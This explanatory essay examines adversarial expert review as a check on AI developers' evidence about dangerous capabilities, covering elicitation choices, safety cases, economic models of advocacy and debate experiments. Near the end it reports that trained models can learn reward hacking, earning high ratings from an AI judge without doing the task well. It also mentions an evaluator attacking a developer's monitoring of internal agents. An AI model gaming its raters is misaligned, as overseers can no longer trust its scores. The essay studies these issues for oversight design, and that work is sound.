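# Expert review by opposing sides: science courts, Team B exercises and advisory committees as checks on AI developers' evidence

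## Evidence supplied by the party being judged, and the idea of opposing experts

Adversarial review checks technical evidence by giving named experts the job of arguing against a claim before someone else decides. Scientists and officials in the United States proposed or tried several forms of it in the 1960s and 1970s, on questions including reactor safety and Soviet missile strength. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because the companies that build the most capable models, called frontier models, also run most of the tests of whether those models are dangerous.

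In many industries, companies supply the evidence about their own products. A drug maker pays for the trials of its drug, and an aircraft manufacturer does much of the testing of its aircraft. The firm has the product long before anyone else does, the public would otherwise have to pay for the tests, and the specialists who understand a new product best tend to work for its maker. The party being judged therefore knows more about the evidence than the judge does, a problem called information asymmetry. For example, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting AI tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), reports that Merck purposely obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, and that many patients ran a substantial cardiovascular risk in the meantime. Even an honest and diligent regulator can miss such data, because it may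 not know what to ask for.

Regulatory capture, a regulator's drift towards serving the industry it oversees, is a different problem from information asymmetry, though each makes the other worse. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) traces the idea to the economist George Stigler, who treated capture as the predictable outcome of regulation because each voter has only a small stake in a rule, while a large company has a large stake and pushes accordingly. Capture can happen without bribery. Officials who expect to work in the industry later may go easy on it, and officials who understand less than the firm's engineers tend to defer to them, a point that *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises against a central AI regulator. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) counts AI among the sectors most prone to capture, because innovation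 is fast, resources are concentrated in a few firms and those firms know far more than the government does. Making a company hand over more data reduces the asymmetry but does little about capture if the officials who read the data still accept the company's interpretation of them.

### How a developer produces a capability finding

A capability finding is a conclusion about whether an AI model can do a dangerous thing, such as give an amateur useful help with a biological weapon. The model's developer usually makes the finding. It matters because most leading developers have published safety frameworks that contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. A model below the threshold can be sold with ordinary precautions.

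A capability threshold is an indirect measure of risk because it is based on what a model can do, not on how often anyone would use the ability or how much damage would follow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with practice in American aviation, where the limit is on the likelihood of harm, and failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

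The developer first picks a kind of harm and imagines how the model could lead to it, which determines which skills are worth measuring. Companies' frameworks concentrate on abilities such as helping with weapons of mass destruction or automating AI research. Ziosi and colleagues observe that the frameworks pay less systematic attention to how customers will deploy a model and what they will connect it to. If the developer leaves a danger off its list, it does not test for that danger and has no findings about it, reassuring or otherwise.

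A developer that builds or adapts a test decides how many questions to ask, whether the model picks from a list or writes its own answer, who grades the answers and which humans serve as the comparison. These choices affect the score. For its o3 model, OpenAI took ProtocolQA, a published set of questions about laboratory procedures, and replaced the multiple-choice format with open-ended answers to make the test harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such a change can improve a test, but they object that outsiders cannot interpret the result unless the developer documents the change. A model that recognises the right answer among several may well fail to produce it unaided.

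The next step is elicitation, the effort put into getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. This is probably the step where outsiders have the most trouble telling good work from bad. The developer chooses the version of the model, the computing time it gets to reason, the number of attempts, and the tools and surrounding software (the "scaffolding") it may use. Test conditions may be more restrictive in all these ways than real use.

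One such choice is how many attempts the model gets at each task, which can determine whether its score crosses the developer's threshold for alarm. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task on one attempt in five, and the developer has decided that a success rate of one half would be alarming. With one attempt per task, the model scores 20 per cent, well below the threshold. If the same model gets four independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent, which is above the threshold. Which figure is relevant depends on the threat. The higher one applies to a person who can recognise a success and try again, and the lower one to a person who has only one chance.

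Safeguards complicate elicitation further. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will score badly on a test made up of them, whatever it knows. If the developer publishes only that score, the model looks safer than it will be once somebody finds a way round the refusals. A reader who sees a low score often cannot tell whether the model lacked the ability, the testers made too little effort or the safeguards made the model refuse.

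The developer next compares the score with the threshold. It has normally written the threshold itself, and it also decides whether the average run or the best run counts, how many runs to make and how much margin to leave for error. Someone must then judge whether a percentage on a set of questions amounts to the ability the threshold describes, and well-informed people can disagree. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had access to a private version and extensive internal data when it reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued in August 2026. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

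Finally, the developer publishes a report, often called a model card or system card, and decides what goes into it. McCaslin and colleagues found that these reports frequently omit basic details of method, and developers tend to write them on tight commercial schedules. The STREAM standard asks a developer to state, among other things, which results would have ruled the dangerous ability in or out, how it elicited the model's abilities, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed with the interpretation. Some omissions are justified, since a full account of a weapons test could help people who want to cause harm. In those cases, the standard suggests that an independent body see the details and add its own statement to the report. STREAM covers only the reporting, however, so a developer could satisfy every item on the checklist even if the test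 itself was weak.

All of this can happen without bad faith. Most of these choices have several defensible answers, but one organisation makes all of them, and it wants to release the model.

### From finding to safety case

A capability finding can become part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), they spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. In principle, the system is treated as unsafe until the argument is convincing.

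Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a current frontier model in four parts. The objective is to keep the risk that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, which safety researchers call an inability argument. The evidence includes test results, consultations with experts on where to set thresholds, and a report from outsiders who attacked the system. The scope covers use by anyone with a free online account and allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and scaffolding. If improvements exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

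A case of this kind depends almost entirely on the capability finding. If the testers elicited the model's capabilities poorly, the claim of inability has no support, however tidy the rest of the document. Critics in other industries have warned that safety cases give a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly think they do. Someone writing a safety case is also trying to show that the system is safe, which makes it harder for them to discover that it is not.

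### Four kinds of outside check

Outsiders can examine a developer's evidence in several ways, and people often use the words for them loosely.

| Check | What the experts do | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Verify a company's claims and compare its practices with a standard | A report on whether the claims and practices hold up |
| Consensus panel | Weigh the evidence together until they can sign a common text | One agreed report |
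| Advisory committee | Hear the evidence and answer questions that an agency has set | Advice, often with a vote, which the agency may reject |
| Adversarial review | Argue against a claim while its defenders answer | A record of the dispute, on which someone else decides |

In AI, the literature on audits is the most developed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that auditors should have deep and secure access to non-public information, and should choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones the company prefers. Practice has lagged behind this proposal, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses their private information. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits that were called "external" although the developer had chosen the assessor, paid for the work and defined its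 scope, and in some cases could veto publication of a bad result.

Adversarial review adds a person whose job is to find the flaw. Take the model that succeeds on one attempt in five, and suppose the developer's test allowed it only one attempt at each task. An auditor with a fixed scope can truthfully confirm that the developer ran the test it described and got 20 per cent. Members of a consensus panel may notice the single attempt, but they must agree on a text, and drafting tends to weaken an objection that only one member holds. An advisory committee will discuss the number of attempts if the agency has asked about it. A challenger has a strong reason to look for that choice, ask for the transcripts and demand a second run with four attempts, and the developer then has to defend its decision on the record. The challenger can also write a risk case, which opposes the safety case by arguing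 from the evidence that the system is not safe enough.

An assigned challenger can also object late in a release schedule without being seen as a nuisance, as a colleague who volunteered the same objection would be, because objecting is the challenger's job. But the role also gives the challenger a reason to exaggerate, so someone else has to make the decision.

Some recent proposals for AI come close to using opposing experts. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would organise reviews around verifying or falsifying the developer's safety claims. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than a hundred people, asks companies to bring in several evaluating organisations and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with company staff. The letter does not ask companies to assign anyone to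 argue the opposing case.

### Four designs, and the position at the end of 2026

Most of the practical experience and argument about setting experts against official or commercial evidence comes from four American examples. The engineer Arthur Kantrowitz proposed the science court in 1967, and a presidential task force developed the idea further in 1976. Expert advocates would have disputed a factual question before scientist judges from other fields, to settle the facts before politicians argued over policy. In the Team B exercise of 1976, outsiders analysed the same intelligence as the government's own analysts to judge whether the official estimates understated Soviet strategic strength and intentions. The Atomic Energy Commission announced hearings on emergency core cooling in nuclear reactors in 1971 and held them from January 1972 into 1973. The hearings examined whether backup systems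 would keep a reactor's fuel from overheating after a major loss of coolant, and whether the commission's interim criteria for those systems, issued in 1971, were good enough. The Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, which operate under a 1972 federal law on such bodies, consider whether a manufacturer's evidence supports the approval of its product.

At the end of 2026, frontier developers still make their own capability findings, and a small group of outside organisations reviews some of them. Most of this outside work has tested models through the interface that customers' software uses, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Embedded assessment, in which evaluators get access comparable to an employee's, began only in March 2026, when one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring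 its internal AI agents. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access, and named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of these assessments vary. Apollo is to have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review. One outside researcher complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. Government AI safety institutes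 also publish tests of their own, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent external evaluators, and Illinois has legislated for annual audits. The public can check even less than the evaluators can. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators gave their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

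## Deciding whether opposing experts will help

An adversarial review needs a second group of experts, access for them, and time for the two sides to answer each other. Before commissioning one, a regulator or a company should ask whether it would learn more from the review than from one competent investigator. Economists have worked out conditions under which rival advocates inform a judge better, and psychologists and computer scientists have tested some of the theory's assumptions.

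### Parties who can withhold facts but cannot forge them

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies a decision-maker who depends on people with a stake in the outcome. They can withhold facts but cannot invent them, because the decision-maker can check whatever they show. The log of a model's test runs is evidence of this kind, provided nobody can edit it.

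With evidence like that, a shrewd judge may not need an opponent. Suppose a developer knows how often its model completes a dangerous task and wants the judge to believe the rate is low. To the judge, the rate is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent. If the judge assumed the average, 50 per cent, when a developer showed no logs, a developer with a rate of 20 or 40 would do better to show them. The judge can work that out, so it infers that a developer that shows no logs has a rate of 60 or 80. A developer at 60 would then rather show its logs than let the judge assume 70. Only a developer at 80 still withholds its logs, so the judge can infer its rate too. Economists call this process unravelling.

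Unravelling requires a judge who knows that the result exists, knows which conclusion the developer favours and assumes the worst when the result is missing. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains that Milgrom and Roberts distinguish this sophisticated judge from an unsophisticated one, who learns only what someone shows them. Many people are unsophisticated in this sense. According to *Naivety about hidden information* (Montero and Sheth, 2019), earlier experiments found that people are not suspicious enough of what a firm leaves out, which is why full disclosure fails in practice. Someone who reads a model card and overlooks a missing result makes the same mistake.

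Rival experts can protect an unsophisticated judge. Suppose a challenger has the same logs as the developer and wants the judge to believe that the rate is high, while the developer wants the judge to believe that it is low. If the judge starts from a guess of 50 per cent, the developer will reveal the true rate when it is 20 or 40 per cent, and the challenger will reveal it when it is 60 or 80 per cent. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, give the general condition that at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is. Two parties who are opponents in name only may not meet this condition. For example, an outside evaluator that hopes the developer will invite it back has a reason to leave out an embarrassing log.

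A judge who treats silence as a sign of a bad result can push developers to disclose, but this unravelling stops part of the way when some developers may not have run the test. If a developer reports no results from giving its model four attempts at a task, the judge cannot easily tell whether it never ran that test or ran it and disliked the answer. This problem is probably worse in AI than in most fields, because elicitation is open-ended and there is always another test that nobody has run.

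### Who will go and look for the evidence

Milgrom and Roberts take the evidence as given, while Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) asks how to get people to search for it. The argument in *Advocates* starts from the fact that whoever hires an investigator can see the final decision more easily than how thorough the search was, so rewards tend to depend on the decision.

Suppose a regulator can tighten a model's safeguards, relax them or leave them alone. Anyone who looks for evidence in favour of tightening finds it with probability 0.5, as does anyone who looks for evidence in favour of relaxing. Each search takes one unit of effort. The regulator changes the safeguards if it receives evidence on only one side, and leaves them alone if it receives evidence on both sides or neither.

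Suppose the regulator now hires a lone investigator who earns a fee only if the status quo changes. Searching one side gives a 0.5 chance of the fee, and so does searching both. An investigator who searches both sides has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of finding only the evidence for tightening and the same chance of finding only the evidence for relaxing, which add up to 0.5. Otherwise the investigator finds nothing, or finds both and they cancel out. The second search takes a unit of effort without raising the chance of the fee, so the investigator searches only one side.

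The regulator can solve the problem by hiring two advocates, one who earns a fee if it tightens the safeguards and one who earns a fee if it relaxes them. When both search, each has a 0.25 probability of winning the fee by finding evidence when the other does not. A fee slightly above four units therefore makes searching worthwhile for both. The regulator gets both searches and pays, on average, little more than the two units of effort they require.

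The figure of 0.5 is convenient but not essential. If each search succeeds with probability p, the lone investigator earns the fee with probability p after one search and 2p(1 − p) after two. The second search therefore changes the chance of earning the fee by p(1 − 2p), which is negative when p is above 0.5. When p is below 0.5, a large enough fee will induce the investigator to do both searches, but the regulator pays more than the effort costs. At p = 0.2, the fee has to be at least 8.3 units, and the expected payment is about 2.7 units for two units of effort. Two advocates would do the same work for an expected total of two units.

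This argument assumes that the regulator cannot pay an investigator for each finding, whichever side it favours. If it could, a lone investigator would have a financial reason to look for evidence on both sides. So when an agency can specify the tests it wants and check that someone ran them properly, one evaluator with a good contract should be enough. Advocates are more useful when nobody can specify the search in advance, as is often the case with elicitation.

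Advocacy also has a drawback that the example omits. A challenger looking for signs of danger may find good evidence of safety and has no reason to share it. Both sides therefore need the same raw records, so that each can find what the other leaves out. Some of the apparent benefit of advocates may also come simply from making two observations instead of one. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that in an influential 1998 model by the economist Hyun Song Shin, the two advocates get two independent observations while the neutral investigator gets only one. A fair comparison for an agency would give the two advocates together the same budget as the single investigator.

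The order of the searches also affects the cost of paying the advocates. If both sides search at once and the developer finds strong evidence early, the challenger can no longer win outright and has little reason to continue unless it is paid for a draw. But a challenger that does no searching could collect that payment too. Beniers and colleagues show that letting one side finish before the other begins costs less, because the second advocate's fee can then depend on what the first one found. A developer's safety case followed by a challenger's risk case follows this order. Searching in turn delays the decision, which matters when a company wants to release a model within weeks.

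### When one side owns the laboratory

The models assume that the parties are roughly equal, which they are not in AI reviews. Gentzkow and Kamenica, for instance, assume that no party can drown out another's evidence with useless material. A large company could do this to a small nonprofit without meaning to, just by handing over everything it has.

The more serious inequality is in who can produce evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica illustrate it with two drug companies. Each drug works for 20 per cent of patients, and nobody knows in advance for whom. Half the patients will buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half will buy only a drug that is more likely than not to work for them. Each company can either let patients find out whether its own drug works for them or reveal nothing.

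If both companies reveal nothing, each sells to 25 per cent of patients. If both reveal, each sells to 34 per cent, because the cautious patients now buy as well. But if only one reveals, it sells to 20 per cent and its rival to 40, because patients who learn that its drug will not work buy the rival's drug or nothing. Each company does better by staying silent whatever its rival does, so both stay silent, and patients learn less than they would if the companies had colluded. The result reverses if each company can also test its rival's drug, because each would expose the other's failures. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition is guaranteed not to reduce information, whatever the parties want, only if each party alone could generate as much information as all of them together.

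AI developers who test only their own models are in the same position as the drug companies, so commercial rivalry between them does not guarantee disclosure. A challenger without access to the model is in an even weaker position. In the earlier example of a model that succeeds on one attempt in five, the challenger can calculate that four attempts would raise the success rate to 59 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent. But if the model always solves one task in five and never solves the others, the rate will stay at 20 per cent. Testing the assumption requires running the model, so if only the developer can do that, the challenger has no evidence for the higher figure.

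When showing evidence is costly, adding a second party can also leave the judge knowing less, even if the two parties have opposite interests. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies parties who may or may not hold evidence, and who bear a cost either for showing it or for hiding it. Showing it is costly when, for example, lawyers must redact it or it reveals trade secrets to competitors. A party that stays silent then looks somewhat worse to the judge than it really is. But if it expects its opponent's evidence to move the judge closer to the truth, it can stay silent and avoid the cost of disclosing. The opponent reasons the same way, so each may withhold evidence it would have shown if it were the only party.

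The effect is reversed when parties pay for hiding evidence rather than for disclosing it. A party that hides a bad result gives the judge too good an impression, but it must expect an opponent to correct that impression, and it still pays the penalty for hiding the result. Each party therefore discloses more when the other is present, so an extra party always helps the judge. Kartik and colleagues mention the 70 million dollars that American regulators fined Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. An AI review should therefore make confidential disclosure cheap and penalize omissions before bringing in a challenger.

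### What the role does to the experts

In the economic models, an advocate knows the truth and chooses what to show, but real experts may come to believe the case they have to make. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They offered 118 experienced forensic psychiatrists and psychologists a two-day training workshop in return for paid consulting work. Of these, 108 later reviewed the same files on four sexual offenders. The researchers told some that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

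Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to score the offenders as more dangerous than did experts who thought they were working for the defence. The gap reached 0.85 standard deviations at its largest, which is a big effect given that the experts had not chosen a side and nobody had asked them to slant their scores. The bias was much larger on the more subjective of the two scoring instruments. Murrie told UVA Health that the adversarial process meant to bring courts closer to the truth was at times "actually distorting the truth."

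This finding is a warning about a developer's own evaluators as much as about challengers, because the evaluators also know which side they are on. It also suggests that two opposed experts should agree on how many tasks a model completed but will differ more on whether that number amounts to a dangerous ability. A judge who splits the difference between them can't be sure of getting close to the truth. Fixing the scoring rules before anyone sees the results would leave less room for bias.

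Experiments on group decisions are more encouraging. Management researchers have tried two ways of organising disagreement. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks a proposed plan; in dialectical inquiry, they also defend a rival plan. Studies usually compare these techniques with giving a group an expert's recommendation and no organised criticism. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise the earlier research as showing that both techniques improve group performance over that baseline. Researchers disagreed about which works better, and Schwenk (1989), in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, pooled the studies to try to settle the question. For someone deciding whether to have an opponent at all, the comparison with uncriticised advice is more useful, though a management exercise is very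 different from a dispute about biological weapons.

Critics may help more if they believe their own objections. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues reported in 2001 that groups produced more and better solutions when a dissenter sincerely held a minority view than when the dissenter was playing a part. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) similarly criticizes both management techniques as "pretend dissent" that people adopt to get the benefits of disagreement without being disliked for it. If this is right, an agency should look for challengers who already doubt the finding, instead of assigning whoever is free. Sincere doubters have their own biases, but experts with no prior conviction can also become partial, as Murrie's did.

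### Judges who cannot see the evidence

A judge in an AI review will often be unable to examine the evidence directly because it is secret, hazardous or too technical. The experiments closest to this situation come from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge chooses between them.

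*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes the usual test with hidden evidence. Both debaters read a long text and argue for opposite answers to a question about it, and the judge sees only their arguments. When Khan and colleagues ran such a test in 2024, human judges were 88 per cent accurate with debate and 60 per cent accurate unaided, while AI judges were 76 per cent accurate with debate and 48 per cent accurate unaided. A program marked the quotations that appeared in the text, so the judge could rely on them without reading the whole text. This is close to Milgrom and Roberts's condition that parties may withhold evidence but not forge it.

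Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. When the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Much of the gain in the earlier work may therefore have come from debaters supplying passages the judge had never seen, and less from their skill at exposing bad reasoning.

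Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied the conditions under which debate helps when nothing is hidden. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The baseline, called consultancy, had a proposer but no critic. Debate raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and had no effect in the other two. Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions the judge endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected right ones about as often as in consultancy.

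The pairings succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one failed pairing, reviewers sampled the judge's correct verdicts and found that it had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of them when it had no critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent when it had one. With a critic, it had begun to summarise the argument instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues say that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a busy official faced with two confident experts could easily start summarising their arguments instead of testing them too.

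In this experiment, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than later rebuttals, so one good written critique may provide much of the benefit of a long hearing. The critic could also agree with the proposer. This matters for the design of a review because a challenger who must object to everything gives the judge less information than one who can report finding nothing wrong.

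In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges as well as 507 human participants across five experiments. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic. In the debate version, participants read a short exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending a different statement, and chose the statement they thought was true. In the consultancy version, a single model argued for one statement and participants could question it.

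| Judge and procedure | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Groups of people, debate then majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Hearing a lone advocate did not improve people's accuracy, but adding an opponent did. Even after a debate, individual judges were wrong more than four times in ten on questions with only two possible answers. Their confidence was some guide to whether they were right. When Carro and colleagues combined the debate and group-discussion samples, overall accuracy after the debate was 61 per cent, rising to 75 per cent among judgments made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100.

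Discussion did not make groups of human judges more accurate, as their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. In panels of copies of one AI model, forcing a consensus lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent, and the judges tended to join the majority whether or not it was right. A review panel would benefit from recording each member's verdict before the members confer.

Another danger is that debaters learn to please the judge. AI developers often train models by rewarding answers that another AI model rates highly, and the trained model may learn to earn high ratings without doing the task well, which is known as reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that adding a turn in which a model critiques the answer kept the judge robust throughout training, and contrasts this with other work in which debate raised accuracy while reward hacking got worse.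 Human advocates who appear before the same panel year after year will also learn its habits.

When a judge cannot see the evidence, then, opposing experts help most if both have read it and someone can verify their quotations. If only the developer has read it, the judge's situation is much closer to hearing from a lone advocate, which did not help at all.

### A short test before convening a review

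No experiment has tested a complete adversarial review of a capability finding, so any rule for when to hold one is a judgement based on partial evidence. These questions cover the conditions that seem to matter most.

1. Would a different answer change the decision? If the safeguards will stay the same either way, the review is not worth its cost.

2. Can the agency list the tests it needs and check that somebody ran them properly? If it can, it should hire one evaluator and pay for the tests.

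3. Can the challenger read the developer's logs and run the model? If not, the agency should secure access first, because a challenger without it can do little more than speculate.

4. Can someone neutral confirm that quotations, logs and scores are genuine?

5. Is there a challenger who is better than the judge at finding errors in this field, and who is free to report finding none? In AI such people are scarce.

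6. Will the judges work through the disputed points themselves? If they will only summarise what each side said, the agency needs different judges or a narrower question.

7. Does a party lose more by hiding evidence than by showing it? Where disclosure is the expensive choice, the agency should change the penalties before it adds an opponent.

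## Framing the question and choosing judges: the science court

An agency that decides to hold an adversarial review must then write the question and choose who will answer it. Either choice can settle the outcome before anyone presents evidence. The science court was meant to make both choices by a fixed procedure. Nobody ever held one in the form its designers wanted, but the debates and partial attempts it prompted show which questions a panel of judges can usefully address.

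### The proposal

*Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) traces the idea to a 1967 article in the journal *Science* by Arthur Kantrowitz of the Avco Everett Research Laboratory. Kantrowitz was worried about what he called mixed decisions, in which a government has to make a moral or political choice that depends on unsettled science. He distrusted the committees of scientists that usually advised governments on such decisions, because members often arrived with their minds made up and did not answer to the public. He wanted to separate the scientific part of a decision from the political part, stop the same people from acting as both advocate and judge, and publish the result. In 1975 he added cross-examination and a standing group of distinguished scientists to serve as judges.

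In *The Science Court*, Mazur (1993), a sociologist at Syracuse University, recalls reaching almost the same design after comparing the disputes over nuclear power and fluoridated water. In his version, the judges could say whether a given dose of radiation would cause a given number of cancers, but they had no special authority on how many cancers a society should accept in return for electricity.

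In 1976 President Gerald Ford's administration set up a task force led by Kantrowitz, with Mazur as a member. *Science* published the task force's interim report that August. About 250 people discussed the plan at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, the following month, and by January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed a trial. A journalist had named the proposal the "science court", a name Kantrowitz never liked. Mazur thinks the name caused trouble nearly from the start, because it reminded people of the authorities who had ruled against Galileo.

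### How the court would have worked

The task force wanted the court to take cases in which the government had a decision to make and experts disagreed about facts that mattered to it. An agency deciding whether to ban the sweetener saccharin would be an example. The court could not take "Should we ban saccharin?" as its question, because that is a policy question. In *Can Government Deal with Science?*, the law professor Martin (1979) suggests asking instead whether saccharin causes cancer in humans and, if so, to what degree and under what circumstances.

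Each side needs a case manager, the expert advocate who prepares and argues its case. The court would invite proposals from interested groups and choose among them much as an agency chooses a contractor. A trade association might manage one case and a consumer group the other. Each would already believe the view it argued, which fits Nemeth's results on sincere dissent.

The judges come from fields next to the one in dispute. A toxicologist who has spent ten years on saccharin understands the evidence best but has probably taken a side. A statistician or a pathologist who has never worked on sweeteners can follow the argument and has less to defend. The critic Richard Talbott saw a contradiction here, since anyone competent to understand a technical dispute has usually formed a firm view of it. Choosing judges from adjacent fields reduces the problem, but they have less expertise, and the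 approach works only if they can learn the subject during the case. A neutral referee, separate from the judges, runs the procedure.

Before any hearing, the case managers exchange lists of factual statements. Statements that both sides accept go into the report as agreed facts. The referee tries to settle disagreements that are only about wording. Mazur considers the list of agreed facts the task force's most important addition to the early designs, because policymakers could use it even if the judges never heard the case.

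At a public hearing, the case managers question each other about the statements still in dispute. Martin values cross-examination because experts with opposite views otherwise tend to publish without answering each other. The judges then issue a report containing the agreed statements, their findings on the disputed ones, and the points on which the evidence supports no finding. They give no opinion on a ban, and their findings stand only until new evidence appears.

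### Whether facts can be separated from values

The physicist Barry Casper made the main objection in 1976. He argued that choosing which questions are significant is usually a political act. A court that hears only about saccharin and cancer will say nothing about people with diabetes who want a sweetener, so its report gives one side an advantage before anyone discusses policy. Casper also thought it undesirable to separate the facts from other considerations, since the facts are important only because of those considerations. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin doubted that anyone could find judges without predispositions. She also expected readers to treat the findings as more final than the judges intended.

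According to Physics Today's *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects*, Kantrowitz replied that the court could take on the factual basis of any issue the parties cared about, provided it kept away from values. This fairly answers the complaint that the agenda would be too narrow, because the critics could add questions to it. But someone still has to decide which questions the court will hear, and he didn't explain in his reply how to do that without a political judgement.

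Mazur gave a more practical reply in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981), arguing that a referee needs to remove only blatant policy preferences from a statement. Values that all the parties share, or that are too subtle to affect the decision, can stay. For example, people on both sides of a nuclear dispute can ask how many cancers a year a plant will cause, even though choosing to ask about cancers involves a value judgment.

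The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who also wrote in *Science* in 1976, distrusted the adversarial method but not the separation itself. They had worked on a dispute over which bullets Denver's police should carry. Ballistics experts rated bullets for stopping power, severity of injury and danger to bystanders, while officials and residents said how much each quality should count, so no expert had to say which bullet was best. Casper's point still applies, though, because someone had to choose the three qualities.

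The philosopher Cranor (1993) makes probably the most damaging version of the objection in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions*. Even if the question is factual, judges must decide how much evidence is enough to answer it. By convention, researchers often accept an effect only if chance alone would produce a result at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. This protects them from false positives, which would mislead later research. A health agency is often more concerned about false negatives, which leave people using a harmful product. If judges apply their usual research standard in the court, they may report that nobody has shown a chemical to cause cancer in humans. The public may take that as reassurance, and the chemical stays on sale.

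An example from Mazur's own chapter supports Cranor. Suppose a study finds more colon cancers among people exposed to radiation, and chance alone would produce such a result 6 per cent of the time. By the usual convention, the claim that radiation causes "significantly" more cancers fails, even though the result clearly suggests that radiation does cause more cancers.

So Mazur seems right that experts can word a factual question acceptably, and Cranor right that values can return in the verdict. An agency can deal with much of this by announcing the standard of evidence before the hearing and asking for the size of an effect and its range of uncertainty instead of a yes or no. Martin would also have the judges label every assumption they use to fill a gap, because putting a guess into a mathematical model is already a decision about how to act in ignorance. Cranor warns that a report stripped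 of all policy judgements may be nearly unintelligible to non-specialists. A good summary can reduce that risk. Casper's objection is harder to resolve through procedure. Drawing up the list of questions is a political job, and an official who answers to the public should do it openly.

### Writing down a disagreement

Mazur tested the early stages of the procedure on a dispute over high-voltage power lines. Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, of the Veterans Administration Hospital in Syracuse, believed that the lines' electromagnetic fields might harm people nearby. Four other experts had argued that the fields were not hazardous. The two sides had testified in the same regulatory hearings but had almost no direct contact in three years. Mazur wrote to them all and acted as referee.

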